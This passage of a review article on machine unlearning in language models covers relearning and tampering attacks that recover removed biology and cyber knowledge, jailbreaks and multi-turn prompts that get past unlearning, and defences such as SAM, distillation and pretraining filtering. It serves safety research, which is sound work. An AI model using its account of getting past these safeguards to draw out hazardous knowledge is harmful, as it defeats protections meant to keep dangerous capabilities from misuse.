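RTT could mislead by teaching a model facts it didn't have, or by failing to recover facts it did have, so Deeb and Roger tested for both errors. They first ran RTT on a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its highest accuracy on V across many runs was 31.2%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and guessing gives 25%, so the model learned little or nothing about V from T. They then built a model that certainly still contained the birthdays after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers until it got 98% of the birthdays right, then ran unlearning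 on only the second half. Its accuracy on the birthdays it should forget dropped to 35%, and RTT raised it back to 83%.

They report the results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after RTT

For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the dates of events, RTT still recovered most of what the model should have forgotten, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain questions to 25%.

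The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract chance. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%. Guessing accounts for 25 points of both scores, so the model has recovered 27.8 of 35 points, or 79%. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, have since run RTT on Llama 3.1 8B with a further filtered version of the WMDP questions. RMU lowered cyber accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and RTT raised it to 54.6%, about 91% of the original above-chance accuracy. Biology accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and rose to 49.8%, only about 64% of the original above-chance accuracy. But this RMU run had also cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, and a model that has lost that much general ability would probably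 do worse on biology questions even if it still had the facts.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so very little had come back. Only RMU still had a high recovery rate.

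Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then test methods for unlearning them, will make some methods look more thorough than they would be on knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind, so their explanation is still a guess.

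The birthday result has also already changed once. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery largely disappeared for two of the three methods. They don't explain why a few repeated names mattered so much. This sensitivity is a reason for some caution about the other three datasets, where the independence of the facts is a matter of judgement. Nobody can run the 31.2% control on those datasets, because no copy of Llama 3 exists that never learned the facts in them.

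Deeb and Roger point out that a low score after RTT would not prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not recover V even though V was still there. RTT also takes a lot of resources, and it needs facts that don't overlap, so it can't test whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming. They add that safety may not require removal, since knowledge that is hard enough to reach could be safe in practice. They still prefer to test for removal because developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

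### Loosely related text

RTT gives the tester hundreds of the removed facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether public material on the same subject would be enough to restore the knowledge. They took 15 WMDP questions, found related public articles and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from them, checking that none directly answered the test questions. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on these paragraphs and asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning by reversed training and 6.2 after the fine-tuning. When unlearned with NPO, it recovered to 4.97, the lowest of the five methods compared. NPO also held up relatively well in Łucki and colleagues' tests. However, an AI grader's quality score is weaker evidence of specialist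 knowledge than an answer checked for correctness.

Their Harry Potter experiment avoids that weakness. They made Llama 2 memorise an excerpt from one of the novels, used reversed training to unlearn it, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about three main characters. At each stage, they tested whether the model could continue 15 passages word for word. The overlap with the real text, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning and 0.78 after fine-tuning. General facts about the characters can't teach a model the exact wording of a page, so the wording must have stayed in the weights.

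A small experiment with lists of first names suggests how retraining can bring back unlearned text. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark", unlearned the lists, and then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" came back in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in a list, but never when the pair had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them, so making "Anthony" likely again did the same for "Mark". Retraining on less related text was less effective, bringing "Mark" back in only 20% of tests with lists of women's names and 9% with gibberish.

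RMU was a partial exception, because Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences about the removed material. Łucki and colleagues had likewise found that a model could regain a good multiple-choice score without conversing well.

### Can users of a closed model get the knowledge back?

Most of these tests require changing weights or activations, which falls outside the threat model Li and colleagues set for RMU. In their view, knowledge that stays in a closed model's weights does no harm as long as no input can bring it out.

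In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared ways of recovering unlearned knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved versions at several strengths, and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the biology knowledge in eleven ways, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with the activations or weights. The original model's accuracy was 70%. For the best version from each method, the most effective input raised accuracy by between 1 and 14 points, while the most effective tampering raised it by at least 31 points for seven of the eight. RMU went from 26% to 34% with altered inputs and to 57% with tampering. The eighth method, built to resist tampering, reached only 36%, but the model could barely hold a conversation.

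Some of the fine-tuning in that study used biology papers from the forget set, so part of the recovery could be new learning. New learning can't explain much of it, because a single update to the weights raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Input tests can show only that a particular attempt failed. Che and colleagues therefore suggest tampering as a cautious check even for closed models. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks. It also recovered at least as much as a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60 of the 65.

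How well a model resists altered inputs depends heavily on the unlearning method. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested models from eight methods with rephrased or padded WMDP questions, using only the models' outputs. Models from RMU and two other methods barely changed and kept their general abilities. Four more also resisted the changes, but had lost some general ability. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model to avoid the words it associates with expertise, did much worse: adding irrelevant text to the questions brought its accuracy back to 57.3%, against 66.5% for the original Zephyr. Jang and colleagues describe RMU's result as robust knowledge removal, but it was robust blocking, because the same published Zephyr model recovered completely once Łucki and colleagues changed its activations.

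Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% on RMU by changing only the input, which looks like the strongest evidence against the closed-model argument. But to find the text they put before each question, they needed the unlearned model's weights and the original model, and an outsider attacking a closed model has neither. The figure has also proved hard to repeat. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) reports only 36.4% with the same technique on the same published model, and still lower figures for two techniques that don't need the weights. For ELM on Zephyr, a conversation over several turns was enough to raise accuracy from 26.6% to 54.1%.

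For RMU on a closed model, the argument has held up fairly well against automated attacks, but people may be better at getting past the unlearning. Deeb and Roger cite an experiment in which hand-written jailbreaks got past RMU after it had resisted many automated ones. Tests on invented facts provide similar evidence. *TOFU* uses plain questions, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that models that do well on those can still reveal the facts in response to strategically worded prompts.

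RMU's damage to neighbouring subjects also looks worse on harder questions than it did on MMLU. Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless, expert-level biology questions on topics close to WMDP's. Zephyr answered 98 correctly before RMU and 47 afterwards. No biologist checked the questions, but a drop of that size suggests legitimate researchers would notice the loss.

People who make the closed-model argument can no longer claim that a jailbroken model would have nothing dangerous to reveal. If the knowledge is still in the weights, unlearning is one more barrier between the user and the knowledge, like refusal training or a filter on requests. It may be useful, since it can fail on different inputs from the other barriers, but anyone who steals the weights also gets the knowledge.

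## Can removal be made to last, and would it make a model safe?

Once researchers knew that a little fine-tuning could undo unlearning, they began to design methods to withstand it. They disagreed about why unlearning was so easily undone. Some thought the unlearned weights were too close to the original ones, and others thought unlearning was changing the wrong parts of the model. A third group doubted that adjusting the old weights could ever be enough.

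### Making the unlearned state harder to leave

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, simulates attacks during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original so that a fine-tuned copy will do worse. Repeating these simulated attacks takes a lot of compute. In Che and colleagues' comparison, TAR resisted tampering best but left the model barely usable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments because it was too compute-intensive and delicate. They also cited Qi and colleagues' finding that it had difficulty resisting fine-tuning and damaged unrelated abilities.

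Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, found a cheaper way to prepare for the attack. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing training technique, to look for weights that stay unlearned even after a small change:

minimise over θ: [largest value of L_forget(θ + δ) for any δ no longer than ρ] + λ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for a change an attacker might make to them, and ρ for the largest change considered. A low forget loss means that the model has forgotten well, so the part in brackets is the forget loss after the most damaging small change. The constant λ sets the weight of the retain loss. For small changes, the most damaging one is a step in the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest, and the bracket is roughly equal to

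L_forget(θ) + ρ × (steepness of L_forget at θ)

In an invented example, two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 1.0, but the steepness is 50 at one and 5 at the other. Adding ρ times the steepness to the loss, with ρ at 0.01, gives totals of 1.5 and 1.05. Training therefore favours the second set, where the loss is flatter, although the two models would score the same on an ordinary test.

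Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO, unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuned the model on a few texts from the forget set. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original Zephyr scores about 64.

| Fine-tuning before the test | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 20 texts, one pass | 43 | 30 |
| 20 texts, three passes | 63 | 41 |
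| 40 texts, one pass | 61 | 50 |
| 60 texts, one pass | 63 | 55 |

SAM clearly slows relearning, and it also helped against jailbreaks. But training on sixty texts still restored about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, and an attacker who can find sixty can probably find more. Unlearning with NPO and SAM also cut the model's MMLU score to 42%, compared with 44% for NPO alone and about 58% for the original Zephyr. Adding SAM to RMU kept MMLU at about 57% but gave weaker protection. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes only three layers, while an attacker can change all of them.

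In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) asked why some unlearned models are easier to restore than others. They used image classifiers, which were small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set, so they could compare unlearned models with retrained ones. Nobody has that comparison for a large language model. Both kinds of classifier got about 50% of the pictures in the forget set right. The researchers then fine-tuned both on the retain set alone, which contains none of those pictures. The unlearned classifiers rose to nearly 100% on the forget set, while the retrained ones stayed at 50%.

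Two properties predicted how well a classifier resisted relearning. One was the distance between its weights and the original's. The other was whether the two sets of weights could be blended in any proportion and still work well, which would mean that no barrier separated them. Siddiqui and colleagues used these properties to design new unlearning methods, known as weight-space regularisation, which resisted relearning better than earlier ones. The result is unusually clear, but it comes from making image classifiers forget individual pictures, which is very different from removing virology from a chatbot.

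### Changing only what is specific to the facts

When a model processes text about a particular virus, much of its activity represents general features of the text, such as that it is in English, that it is a research paper and that its subject is biology. If unlearning disrupts these general representations, almost any later fine-tuning will repair them, and the facts about the virus may come back as well.

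*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, published in September 2025, proposes to remove facts without disturbing the activation patterns that many texts share. The method identifies these patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It then removes them from the calculation of each update to the weights, so the update falls mainly on what is specific to the fact. On Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports that the method lowered accuracy after a fine-tuning attack 80 times as much as the best rival method for biology, and 30 times as much for cybersecurity. These ratios make the improvement sound larger than it is, because the rival hardly lowered accuracy at all. The model's loss on ordinary Wikipedia text rose by only 0.1%, which is perhaps the more useful result.

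Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this kind of approach to work. They split the activations on hazardous text into separate directions. Fine-tuning on similar text undoes the unlearning along each direction at a rate proportional to the square of the activations' typical size in that direction. If the activations are ten times as large in one direction as in another, unlearning wears off there a hundred times as fast. Changes to directions with small activations should therefore last longer. The proof relies on a linear approximation of training and assumes that the attacker's text resembles the forget set, so it explains why these changes tend to last longer but doesn't guarantee that they will.

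### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether training a model to give the right outputs is enough to make removal last. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages, so that it appeared to have unlearned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual one learned Korean far faster.

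They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Both imitators had trained on the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean came from their starting weights.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. A copy that starts from random weights gets only its teacher's outputs, so it can't learn knowledge that the teacher holds in its weights but never expresses. Lee and colleagues confirmed this with ordinary unlearned models as teachers, whose copies relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than the teachers did. But any knowledge that leaks into the outputs can pass to the copy. In an arithmetic test where the models were supposed to forget multiplication and division, distillation worked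 less well with an RMU teacher that still got 6.8% of those problems right than with another teacher that got 1.3%.

Starting from random weights means training a whole model again. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), reduces the cost by damaging the unlearned model only partly before it learns to imitate its former self:

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

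N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to wipe out. For example, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.8 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. A higher α makes the result harder to reverse but requires more training to repair the damage.

At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computation. For the smallest Llama 2, that share of pretraining would still take 110,000 to 147,000 GPU hours. The bigger saving is in labelling, because a developer has to identify examples amounting to only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A company that already planned to distil its model could unlearn first with little extra computation.

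These figures come from the language and arithmetic tasks, where UNDO also outlasted SAM in longer fine-tuning attacks. On WMDP the advantage mostly disappeared. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The model relearned more slowly than before, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, on text amounting to 0.015% of the original corpus, but this experiment doesn't show whether they are right.

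### Leaving the texts out of pretraining

If lasting removal takes nearly as much compute as training a new model, a developer might do better to keep the hazardous texts out of the original training data. Lee and colleagues considered such filtering impractical at the scale of web data. O'Brien and colleagues tried it in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) and found that it took fairly little compute, at least for biology.

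The filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared more than 90% of the data without further review. The remaining documents could go to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

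O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The "strong filter" removed every document the keyword list had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The "weak filter" added the classifier in the final stage only. It classified almost half of the flagged documents there as harmless, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%. Other text replaced the removed documents, so the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

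Filtering out so much harmless text did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the biology questions, the filtered models scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer separately, and somewhat better than chance when they saw the options together. When the options were shown together, circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did. Circuit breaking is a relative of RMU that trains a model to turn its activations on harmful text at right angles to the original ones.

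The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted better than all the others in every tampering test except one, which altered activations and used multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

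Li and colleagues had objected to filtering because an attacker could restore the material by fine-tuning. In the experiment, this took more work than undoing any of the unlearning methods tested, but still not much. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred fine-tuning steps could run thousands. They think good data would be the main obstacle, since experts had to assemble the WMDP material at considerable cost, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. That seems plausible for biology, but they did not test how much effort an attacker would need to collect it.

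They also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the forget set with errors and added the result to the final stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

All this evidence comes from one subject and from models weaker than others of their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and they did not turn the models into chatbots. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from what remained.

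### Supplied text, dual use and recombined skills

Even a model that has never learned a fact can use it when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, choosing ones that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, and the two defences together resisted most attacks better than either alone. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

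A year earlier, Shumailov and colleagues had argued more generally in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that someone can reintroduce even perfectly removed knowledge through the prompt, because a capable model can learn from it. They concluded that developers would still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

The problem has grown as models have gained search tools. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted invented personal details in an AI agent's weights, its prompt or the collection of documents it could search. When the details were in the prompt or the documents, the agent revealed them on 22 to 86% of queries, although TOFU-style tests detected no leak. Unlearning that edits weights cannot remove details from either place. None of the twenty published methods they tried demonstrably removed a detail from the weights either. The study used models of 7 to 9 billion weights and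 private data instead of weapons knowledge, but editing weights cannot remove either kind of information from a prompt or document.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can look up a dangerous fact gains little from a model that looks it up for them. This is fair for isolated facts, but it is less convincing when the person has found a paper and can't follow it, because language models are good at explaining difficult papers.

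In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (January 2025), Barez and colleagues argue that much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, so vaccine researchers and network defenders need the same facts as attackers. A model may also combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful. Removing one dangerous fact won't prevent this, and removing all the pieces would also remove much of the science. Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that a model's developer doesn't control how people use its outputs, and that even a harmless answer can serve a harmful project.

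The usual answer to the dual-use problem is to give vetted users something extra, such as access to the original model, as Li and colleagues proposed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a neater arrangement, in which everyone uses the same filtered model but trusted users' sessions can also consult a database of the missing material. This makes good use of the model's ability to work with supplied text, which is a weakness in other settings. Only the provider of a closed model can do this, because it has to know who is asking.

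Recombination is harder to address, and the best defense is probably several layers of protection. A provider can screen requests and answers in addition to removing knowledge. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) proposes another layer, which changes the model's activations during a response if the input touches on a forbidden subject. Users who can only send queries would find this layer hard to undo by fine-tuning, but anyone with the weights could run the model without it.

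### What developers have done

By August 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed, how much of it there was or how they checked that the filter worked.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a before-and-after comparison in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. The company had reason to look beyond refusals, because the US standards agency NIST had reported that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by the British and American governments.

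Moonshot removed cyber-related material from both the training texts and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It kept the general coding material. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that, on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the cyber material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The extra training had added about 57 points, and removing the cyber material reversed only about a sixth of that gain.

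This is a weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was already in the weights. Hacking is also less suited to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and they note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models behave better. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. According to the company's account, as summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, nobody had set out to teach the model to hack, and the ability grew with broad training on code and related tasks. Barez and colleagues had warned of something close to this.

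Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, which is a more modest goal than making the model safe. By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts made a difference by that standard. DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the uncut K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than V4.1-Flash, and the released version is slightly worse.
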